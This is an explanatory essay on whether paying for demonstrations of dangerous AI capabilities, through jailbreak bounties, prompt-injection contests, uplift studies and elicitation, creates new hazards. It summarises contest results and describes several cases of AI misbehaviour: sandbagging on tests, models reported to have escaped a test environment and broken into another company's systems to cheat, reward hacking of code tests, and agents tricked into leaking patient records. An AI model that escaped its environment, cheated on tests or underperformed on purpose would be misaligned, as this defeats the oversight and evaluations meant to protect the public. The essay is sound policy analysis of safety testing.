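# When rewarding demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities encourages creating them

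## What is rewarded, and what would count as creating a danger

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. AI developers, governments and independent testers look for such abilities before and after a model is released. They also reward other people for finding them. Companies pay bounties for inputs that defeat their models' protections, contest organisers give prizes for similar inputs, and researchers publish papers showing the worst a model can do.

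Most of this work is defensive, and much of it finds problems that already existed. But someone seeking a reward may write a new attack, or train a model to do harm to show that it can. The rewards may therefore add to hazards as well as reveal them, which matters to anyone who funds, runs or regulates AI testing. Virologists and computer security researchers were debating similar problems well before AI developers faced this one.

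*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only if it substantially lowers some obstacle on a realistic route to causing harm, so an impressive skill isn't necessarily dangerous. By that definition, the danger depends on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't give an ordinary person centrifuges or fissile material, but it may be more useful to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

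### Why testers look for the maximum

If a tester asks a model ten questions about breaking into a network and the model declines all ten, the tester has little evidence that the model can't do it. The test only measures how the model responds to someone who gives up easily. An attacker can reword the question, give the model better tools, let it try a hundred times or, with a copy of the model, train the refusals away.

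The remedy is elicitation, which means actively trying to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, added tools or further training. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote down an early version of the practice in March 2024 and gave three reasons for it. First, someone might steal the model, release it openly or modify it from inside the company. Second, even if the model stays where it is, many users will try many approaches, and nobody can be sure of the limit of what clever prompting will achieve. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has tuned the model to fail a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, and elicitation makes this harder to do.

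METR's procedure starts with basic training in following instructions and using tools. The tester then works through practice tasks and sorts the remaining failures. "Spurious" failures are easy to fix and unrelated to how capable the model is. Examples include a software bug that cuts off the instructions and an ethical refusal, which a little more training would probably remove. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs fall between the two, since a fix that helps on one task may hurt on others. The tester honestly tries to overcome the real failures during practice and accepts those that persist in the final test, but must fix every spurious failure or else count the attempt as a success. At the end, the tester declares that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically.

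So refusals, the safeguard that the public sees most often, don't affect this measurement. Allowing testers to count an attempt as a success lets them estimate what a stronger version of the model could do without building that version, which was part of METR's purpose. Danger can therefore be measured without increasing it, at least sometimes. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

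According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, how hard testers should try depends on which attackers they stand in for. These testers are a red team, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model. But no red team can stand in for the entire machine learning research community, which keeps publishing better methods. Terrorists can read those papers too, so each published improvement raises the level of attack that the next test has to match, and developers have to repeat their evaluations as methods advance.

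### What developers must now do in Europe

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as voluntary but accepts adherence to it as a way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the testing duties. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

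Those duties closely resemble METR's ideas, and appear in full in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of missing an ability, including through sandbagging, where a model underperforms because it is being tested. Their elicitation skill must at least match that of the people who might plausibly misuse the model. They must also test their safeguards under attack, and give evaluators adequate computing power, enough time (at least 20 business days for most risks) and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must include qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

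The Code's glossary defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" so that testers can measure their full range. Under the Code, enhancing a model's capabilities is therefore an ordinary part of measuring them.

Most of the rewarded activities that concern critics are also normal compliance work. Samwald and colleagues list red-teaming, human uplift studies and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad property so they can study it) as examples of evaluation methods, and bug bounties and public leaderboards as ways to monitor models after release. For outside evaluators, the inducements in the text are access and publication more than money. Independent evaluators must not depend financially on the developer. The developer must give them free access, must not retaliate against those who keep to the rules, and normally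 must not delay publication by more than 30 business days, though a longer delay is allowed if disclosure would materially increase the risk. Evaluators lose the protection if they intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

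### Four settings and their rewards

In a public contest, organisers put one or more models online and invite people to make them misbehave. Contestants often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. These safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a deployed model from giving harmful help. If the target is an AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools, contestants may instead use prompt injection, placing hostile instructions in material the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. Winners can expect money and a place on a public leaderboard. For someone who wants a job in the field, the ranking may matter more than the prize. The ranking also gives contestants a reason to keep producing attacks after the first one has shown that the model can be made to misbehave.

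In a private bounty, the developer sets conditions in advance and pays for reports of flaws that meet them, often on terms that keep the details confidential. A typical target is a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different harmful requests and is therefore much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Money is the main reward, though public credit and an invitation to the next programme also matter. The wording of the conditions is important because people make what the developer will pay for. A developer that pays only for complete, working attacks will receive few reports of promising but incomplete ones.

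An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Researchers divide volunteers into groups, give them all the same task, and compare the results. The task is typically a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for such studies of biological and chemical risks, and for practical thresholds for how much uplift is too much. Volunteers may be paid for their time and sometimes receive a bonus for doing well. Researchers get publications and further funding, and the sponsor gets evidence for a decision about releasing the model.

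Developers also run internal tests with the safeguards reduced. Redwood Research describes two common methods. Testers either prompt a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, or train the model further on the particular dangerous task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses such tests. The company first checks whether the unprotected model has the capability to cause severe harm. If it does, the company adds safeguards and has a red team try to defeat them. Because a real attacker might put in far more effort, the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a loosened version of them.

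The people who do this internal work earn salaries, publications and professional standing. The model can also be rewarded in the technical sense used in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A program or a person scores the model's attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Rewarding success at a dangerous task therefore changes the model itself. But the developer often has a commercial interest in not finding dangerous capabilities. In the scheme that Shah and colleagues describe, if the company finds that the model lacks a capability, it need not add safeguards against that capability's misuse. A weak test takes less work and can also spare the company the expense of safeguards, which is a good reason to want outside evaluators.

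### Five things a demonstration can produce

Discovering a weakness is very different from creating a means of exploiting it, though both are easily called "findings" in these settings.

The most harmless of the five products is knowledge of an existing weakness, and it is the only one that is purely a discovery. The tester learns that a particular model, as it stands, will do a particular harmful thing. Anyone could have found the flaw, and once the developer fixes it, the knowledge loses most of its value to an attacker.

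A new attack technique is harder to classify as either discovering a danger or creating one. A useful test is whether the method works on other models or still works after the original model is fixed. If it does, someone has created a new tool that repairing the original model won't eliminate. One could argue that every jailbreak is a discovery, since the model would have responded to that input whether or not anyone typed it, but the same reasoning would imply that the lockpick was discovered rather than invented.

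Testers may also end up with a model that has a new harmful ability. Elicitation is meant to reveal what a model can already do, but further training can also teach it new skills. Redwood Research points out that developers sometimes draw their training tasks and test tasks from different sources because a model trained directly on a harmful skill may simply learn it. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever a certain date appears in its instructions. A high score after such training could therefore reflect either an existing ability or a new one, and the tester now has a model that does the harmful thing more readily than before. The case for such training is still strong when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because outsiders will be able to retrain it too. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues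 recommend that tests before release include deliberate retraining for harm.

Another category is hazardous artefacts, which are files that other people can copy and use. One example is a dataset of dangerous questions with correct answers, which testers may need to score a model. Another is an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw. Someone with a working exploit may be able to use it without understanding how its author found the flaw.

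Finally, demonstrations teach people new skills. A contest that attracts beginners will turn some of them into competent attackers, and a volunteer in an uplift study may also learn from taking part. Most will presumably use what they learn for defence, or not at all, but an organiser cannot erase that knowledge the way they can delete a dataset.

A single project can produce several of these: a retrained model, the data that trained it, and a researcher who knows how to do it again.

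### Three questions for the evidence

For each body of evidence, the questions are whether the product was new, whether it would have appeared anyway, and whether it spread beyond its makers. The clearest case of creating a danger would be a new product that nobody else was about to produce and that then spread, though real cases are usually more mixed.

Whether a capability is new depends on what attackers can already do. CSIS recommends asking what risk a model adds beyond the tools a given actor already has, and the same comparison works for a jailbreak or a dataset. An attack that repackages a trick from a public forum may win a prize without giving anybody a new ability, but a technique that specialists know can still be new to a novice.

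The counterfactual is what would have happened, and when, if nobody had rewarded the demonstration. No one can observe it directly, so the best available evidence is independent rediscovery, where other people reach the same result without the reward. Often the product would probably have come later anyway, and then the question is how much later. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with public weights trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. An ability that testers first bring out of a closed model might therefore be widely available within a year whatever the testers do. That reduces the added danger, but it also means early warning gives defenders little time to prepare.

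Makers can partly control whether a product stays with them. Researchers can keep a harmful model on a secured machine and delete it afterwards, but they can't undo publishing its weights. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to have appropriate information security, and developers who publish summaries of their risk reports must remove details that would undermine their safeguards. Containment can also fail without anyone deciding to publish. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

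## What incentive theory and expert judgement predict

The usual economic objection to rewarding demonstrations of dangerous capabilities is that people supply more of whatever someone pays for. The usual reply is that not knowing what an AI system can do is also dangerous. Both arguments rest more on theory and professional judgement than on measurement, but they help identify when a reward is likely to do harm.

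### Bounties that increase the supply

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi offered a bounty on rats because they feared that rats from China would bring bubonic plague. The historian Michael Vann, who found the records in a French archive, tells the story in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018). The daily count of dead rats began at about 500 and at one point passed 20,000. Officials paid for tails because they didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months they noticed live rats without tails, and then discovered that villagers outside the city were farming rats. Traders were also smuggling rats in from across northern Vietnam. In a later interview, Franceschini's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann explains that the farmers cut off the tails and released the rats so they could breed. The daily totals don't separate farmed rats from wild ones, so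 the size of the fraud is unclear.

In a more famous story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. When the payments stopped, the breeders supposedly released their snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001, but the story probably isn't true. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, traces the claim to an 1873 newspaper report about Madras, which said only that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras. Madras had paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes in a year, and the report suggested that the government had cut the reward because of the expense.

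In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that cobra breeding was "highly improbable" and that cobras had never bred in confinement, as far as its secretary knew. Four years later Joseph Fayrer, the India Office's senior medical adviser, wrote that venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay. The snake-rescue group found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. That doesn't prove nobody ever bred a cobra for money, but the Hanoi case is the one supported by evidence.

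The naturalists also thought the rumour arose because people who found snake eggs in the wild were keeping them until they hatched, then claiming the reward if the snakes were venomous. They thought the government should encourage this, presumably because most of those snakes would have hatched anyway. Breeders and collectors of wild eggs both hand over dead snakes, but only breeders add to the number of snakes. Fayrer's point also matters, because nobody will create a danger for a bounty that doesn't cover the cost of creating it.

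Jailbreaks are more like rats than cobras, since a contestant can try many variations on a prompt quickly and cheaply. But the French offered their bounty to reduce the number of rats, and farmers cheated by breeding them. A developer that offers a bounty for a universal jailbreak is asking somebody to make one, so even an honest participant may produce a new attack. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what the developer does with the attack and who else gets hold of it. Most of the data on how strongly people respond to larger bounties come from software security.

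### Who pays for a leak

A contestant who finds a new attack collects the prize, but if the contestant later boasts about the method in a chat group and somebody uses it, the victims bear the loss. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and they expect people to take too little care to prevent it. The organiser has more to lose than the contestant, since a leak would damage its reputation, but it would still suffer only a small part of the harm from a biological attack. One proposal from debates about pathogen research is to make laboratories buy insurance, so that they pay for the risk in advance.

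The risk of a leak also grows with the number of participants. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of leaking something, and their lapses are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. To reduce that to about 10%, the organiser would have to cut each person's chance to about 0.1%. So a contest open to the public needs either extremely careful participants, which seems unlikely, or findings that would do little harm if they leaked.

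The information a leak must contain to cause harm depends on the type of danger. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Among the types it names, a data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard requires only the general idea, because a capable person can work out the rest. An attention hazard can come from information that is already public. An attacker has many ways to do harm and doesn't know which will work best, so a defender who publicises the most serious weaknesses saves the attacker some searching.

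By this account, a contest organiser who keeps the winning prompts secret addresses only the data hazard. Announcing that somebody defeated a model's biological safeguards still tells other people that it can be done, and Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can be enough to make imitation more likely. Secrecy is also risky because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

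In his discussion of military research, Bostrom argues that a country far ahead of its rivals may gain little by inventing the next weapon, because the design will eventually leak to them. A country that is behind, or only just ahead, has better reasons to continue. The same reasoning suggests that a red team should worry most about inventing attacks far beyond what real attackers can manage. However, Bostrom was cataloguing possible harms, and deliberately did not try to determine how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information.

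### The unilateralist's curse

People can make a bad disclosure without being careless or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Although they all mean well, the most optimistic scientist makes the decision for the whole group.

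Suppose an action has a true value V that nobody can observe. Each of N people estimates it as V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is −1, the action is harmful. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each person acts only when their error is greater than 1. The probability of this is 1 − Φ(1), or about 16%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that at least one person acts is 1 − Φ(1)^N, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

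Everybody in this model cares only about the common good. If acting also brings each person a private benefit worth 0.5, perhaps a prize or a publication, then an error above 0.5 is enough to make them act. Each person's chance of acting wrongly rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of four does so rises from 50% to 77%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests. In one version of the model, possible actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values follow the same normal distribution as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is positive. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, the threshold rises to 1. People can also discuss their evidence first, but when the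 information is hazardous, that discussion may itself be the disclosure they're deciding whether to make.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one person can block a project, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the group will abandon too many good projects. So giving every worried researcher a veto over testing would be a mistake.

The model fits publication better than it fits testing. Any participant can publish and nobody can take the information back, whereas a flaw that stays inside a secure laboratory harms nobody. The model's assumption that people make errors independently is also doubtful, since AI safety researchers read many of the same papers and talk to each other. Shared errors make it less likely that one person will misjudge badly and act alone, but they also make consultation less useful, because colleagues may all be wrong in the same way.

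### The case for telling people what AI can do

Paul Christiano made the opposite case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He then ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Christiano thought the benefits of publishing test results were much larger than the harm. Some people who worried about AI taking control from humans thought that publishing the results would attract investment and speed up a dangerous technology, and he agreed that this would happen to some extent.

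Christiano's main concern was surprise. A company that underestimates its models won't spend enough on securing them against theft. Even a cautious company may trust a test because it wrongly believes that its model can't tell the test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and reckless policies become harder to defend once those abilities are clear. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk by "tens of percent".

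He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. One reason was that the people building AI already had a good sense of what it could do, so publication would mostly inform outsiders. Another was that enthusiasts were already pushing about as hard as the supply of chips and trained researchers allowed. He also doubted that secrecy would hold back many ideas. Getting a model to reason step by step before it answers was an important advance, and several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release.

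Christiano also argued that speeding up AI now, particularly by improving agents built from language models, would slow it down later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day, slower progress later would give back about half a day. He valued a day in that later period at roughly two days in 2023, because governments and safety researchers would be working much harder on the problem by then. On those figures the loss and gain cancel out. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day plausible, and at 0 nothing would offset the lost day.

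Christiano's argument about agents was the most controversial part of his case. At the time, an agent worked by splitting a task into steps that a person could read and understand, and he thought this made agents an unusually safe form of AI. A critic in the comments predicted that developers would instead train agents from start to finish in complicated environments, which would make their behaviour difficult to check. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. This claim looks weaker now, because *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition of the research priorities that Bengio and colleagues later updated, cites a system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without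 solving the problems.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this point. Even the critic thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, and Christiano told another reader that either half of the argument was enough by itself. A different commenter thought the most important issue was what people would have tried anyway, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had set up with destructive goals. If users are about to build such an agent, a developer should build it first under controlled conditions and see what happens, but it is much harder to justify building a better version than any user would have attempted.

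Other readers worried that AI companies might compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous capabilities, since that would show they had the strongest model. One suggested remedy was to publish only the best result on each task, without naming the model that achieved it. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. It had also left out transcripts and details of the agents, which Christiano thought it should eventually publish.

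Christiano helped start ARC Evals and encouraged it to do this work, so he was defending his own project. He admitted that such a one-sided list of arguments might look suspicious, but said he had supported the project because he already believed them. More importantly, he was writing about what models can do and about modest improvements to agents, so his case for publishing a test score doesn't automatically extend to paying for a working jailbreak.

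### When a demonstration helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publishing a finding is more likely to help defenders if attackers would have discovered it anyway, or would struggle to use it, and if defenders can find a good fix and get it to everyone who needs it. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since a company can write a patch and send it to its users, but AI misuse may not. If a new technique produces convincing fake messages, for example, there may be no fix that stops people from believing them. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure customs of computer security.

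A small calculation shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose a tester finds a flaw and reports it to the developer. Let q be the chance that attackers would have found it anyway, F the chance that a fix works, L the chance that the finding leaks, and H the harm if attackers use it. The test prevents harm when attackers would have found the flaw and the fix stops them, so the expected benefit is qFH. It causes harm when attackers would not have found the flaw but learn of it from a leak, so the expected harm is (1 − q)LH. The numbers below are only illustrative.

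| Type of flaw | q | F | L | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find and fix, well contained | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.24H | 0.035H |
| Hard to find and fix, poorly contained | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005H | 0.19H |

In the first case, testing prevents about seven times as much expected harm as it causes. In the second, it causes 38 times as much as it prevents. H appears on both sides, so the severity of the harm changes the size of the difference but not which side is larger. The two sides are equal when q = L/(F + L), and testing is worthwhile when q, the chance that attackers find the flaw themselves, is higher than that. The threshold is about 6% with the first row's values for F and L, and 67% with the second row's.

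This creates a problem for the most ambitious elicitation. The harder a red team works, the more likely it is to find things that no real attacker would have found soon, which lowers q. A prize for the most impressive attack may therefore attract the findings that are hardest to justify on defensive grounds. A prize for attacks that an ordinary criminal might try would be safer, but it would also miss more.

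The calculation may overstate the benefit because it ignores leaks of flaws that attackers would eventually have found anyway. Such a leak could let them strike before the fix is ready. If a leak always defeated the fix, the benefit in the first row would fall only from 0.24H to 0.228H, but a long head start for attackers could matter much more. The calculation also overstates the cost by assuming that the fix does nothing to limit the damage from a leak. If the developer has already fixed the flaw when the leak happens, the first row's cost falls from 0.035H to about 0.007H, assuming that the fix works as often in that case.

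It also treats each flaw as separate. A new technique may work against many models, including some whose owners never hear about it, and the people who developed it keep their skills. A demonstration may also persuade a company to delay a release or a government to act even if nobody can fix the flaw, which is the kind of benefit Christiano had in mind. Nobody can observe q, and a tester who wants to publish has an incentive to believe that attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

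### Asking the experts

In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American funder of AI safety work, planned to fund better measurements of what language models could do. It wanted benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agents doing difficult real-world work, and other research on the near-term abilities and effects of language models. In its request for proposals, it said that almost no existing benchmark measured progress towards the extreme capabilities that worried many experts.

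Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, expected the work to speed up AI somewhat but to do more good than harm. To check that she wasn't falling for the unilateralist's curse, she sent a survey to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. They included academics, policy specialists and employees of AI companies. Thirty of them replied (Cotra, 2023, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*).

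Respondents first gave their instinctive reaction. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. They also rated how independent their views on the subject were, and 25 chose 4 or 5 out of 5. The main question was whether the programme would be positive or negative, ignoring other uses of Open Philanthropy's time and money.

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive or lean positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
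| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Some of the written answers were less enthusiastic than these totals suggest. Nate Soares, who chose "no idea", thought that evaluations might create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do after discovering a dangerous capability. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but said his view depended on how much of the money would go into building more capable agents. He thought a $5 million training run on a wide range of game environments would be bad, but training runs costing less than $1 million were probably fine. Another respondent was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about the broader programme, because the tests were more focused on safety and did less to advance AI in general.

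The result is decent evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the wishes of most of her colleagues, which is what she wanted to know, but weaker evidence that the colleagues were right. She chose the people to ask, and she told them in her email that she wanted to launch the programme and thought it worthwhile. One reader objected that an independent party should have run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field and the answers weren't anonymous. Seventeen people didn't reply, and their views might have been different. Cotra is also married to Christiano, so she barred ARC Evals from applying for the money.

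The survey also wasn't about jailbreaks. Open Philanthropy excluded jailbreak demonstrations from the programme, along with projects meant to build more capable agents. In practice, measuring agents was hard to separate from building them. A critic whose post The Nonlinear Library republished as audio complained that the grants would fund agent development, and pointed to OpenDevin, an open-source agent that carries out software projects autonomously. The critic quoted Max Nadeau, who had told applicants in a webinar that making a benchmark would usually require some work on a capable agent, but that most of the effort should go into "performing the measurement". An agent capable enough to show what a model can do may also be useful to other people.

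### Does AI have a gain-of-function problem?

Virologists use the term gain-of-function research for work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and in policy debates it usually means work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. People on AI safety forums have argued about whether some AI experiments belong in the same category. One writer suggested applying the term to research that makes AI systems able to do things "no sane person wants them to do", such as recognising whether they are in a test or the real world. The writer also acknowledged that if nobody ever builds any part of a dangerous system, it's hard to know whether a method for detecting one would work.

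A reader replied that this definition was too broad. Putting a gene for insulin into bacteria gives them a new function, but it doesn't make them more infectious or harmful, so it isn't what biologists worry about. An AI equivalent would need to list specific abilities that researchers should avoid training into models, such as finding previously unknown software flaws. That seems sensible, although such a list would also cover some useful defensive work.

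In another exchange, a critic complained that the arguments for deliberately producing small examples of AI misbehaviour were the same as those for gain-of-function research on viruses. A defender of the experiments answered that a weak model that learns to outwit a weak overseer is no threat, and can still teach researchers how a stronger model might behave. The critic argued that if weak and strong models misbehave for the same reasons, the failures will show up in weak models anyway, with plenty of time to study them, and if the reasons differ, the demonstrations probably won't persuade anyone. The defender replied that researchers can deliberately cause a failure in a weak model, for example by giving it a weak overseer, even if the same failure wouldn't appear while developers were doing their best to prevent it. But the defender accepted that some experiments carry real risks, including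 training a model on tasks close to a dangerous one to see how near it is to having the dangerous ability. The defender wanted outside oversight for those experiments, partly because the people least worried about an experiment are the most likely to do it.

Song and colleagues made a similar distinction in the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, whose contributors included staff of several leading AI companies and government institutes. They thought that even competitors would often benefit from warning each other that a new system could help criminals. But they cautioned that techniques that bring out more dangerous abilities, unlike tests that only measure them, "could be sensitive to share".

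## What prize contests and jailbreak bounties have produced

Since 2023, contest organisers have recorded millions of attempts to make AI models misbehave, including which models failed and how often. These records show what people produce when paid to attack models. Records from private bounties are much sparser, partly because participants may have to keep their findings confidential.

### The public contests

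In 2023 a contest called HackAPrompt set ten challenges based on real applications. Contestants could attack any of three language models, including the ChatGPT of the time. About 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). In a contest the following year at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, each team built defences to try to protect a secret, then tried to extract other teams' secrets. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) lists the funder of the prizes as Open Philanthropy, which had kept jailbreak demonstrations out of Cotra's programme.

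In 2025 the contests moved on to agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a month-long challenge in March and April. The UK government's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and judging partner, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also helped fund it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models and placed in 44 simulated jobs. In one, contestants had to make an agent working as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of task.

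Contestants could win money from the $171,800 prize fund for the most successes, for being the first to break a particular model on a particular task, or for a newcomer's first success. The contest paid 161 people (Gray Swan, 2025). The top ten received about $53,700 between them, nearly a third of the fund, as well as fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the Institute. The top five tied on 924 successes each, so speed decided their order. With 22 models and 44 tasks, there were only 968 combinations to break, and these five appear to have broken almost all of them. Under such a scoring system, a contestant can score repeatedly with one attack that works on many models.

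Late in 2025 Gray Swan began a series devoted to prompt injection. Its first round offered $40,000 over three weeks and attracted 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave its user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. New rounds were planned for every quarter, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, lists one each in June, July and August 2026.

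Another contest in 2025 tested whether published defences against prompt injection would hold up against people who kept adapting to them (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). More than 500 people competed for $20,000 across 40 challenges, and together they beat all 40. A successful entry scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The shortest successful entry on each challenge also earned $200, but a rival could take that money by finding a shorter one.

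Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest was again about prompt injection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the public contests use only models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private contests for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements, and some of these use models without safeguards. In the public contests, a person must stay in charge of every agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that is misbehaving. The company also watches for agents escaping from the test environment, a sensible precaution after the escape OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the targets include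 the software that developers use to run agents in real products. Successful entries should therefore be closer to attacks that would work outside the contest.

Attacks are cheap to buy through prize contests. The prize money came to about $2.77 per successful attack in the agent challenge and $4.63 in the first prompt injection round. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

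But attacks succeed more easily in a contest than in the real world. Contestants in the prompt injection round could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly what action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real ones succeed.

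### Were the attacks new?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the prompt injection data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described these events as ones in which participants "compete to develop new attacks". Most of the successful entries were new in the narrow sense that nobody had written the same text before, but that does not show they contained new ideas.

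Most of the evidence suggests that contestants mainly used ideas already in circulation. In September 2025 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for companies, and Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) concluded in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that the players were very good at getting past safeguards with known techniques, but much less successful against defences with several layers. Of the 217 people who solved at least one challenge, 213 solved the easiest and only 74 solved the last.

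Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to label the strategies in each entry, grouped more than 150,000 labels into about 1,000 clusters, and reduced these to 27 strategies, with people checking the final list. Two of the three most successful strategies were forms of social engineering that researchers had discussed some time before. The team thought it unfortunate that such old methods still worked.

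This way of counting probably understates novelty, because sorting 150,000 descriptions into 27 categories groups unusual attacks with the familiar ones they most resemble. Still, if the contest had produced many completely new kinds of attack, some should have been successful enough to appear near the top of the list.

Zou and colleagues found a similar mixture in the agent challenge. Contestants had tailored most attacks to one model and one task, but a significant minority worked on many models and tasks after small changes. These adaptable attacks are more like tools, whereas a tailored attack mostly provides knowledge of one weakness.

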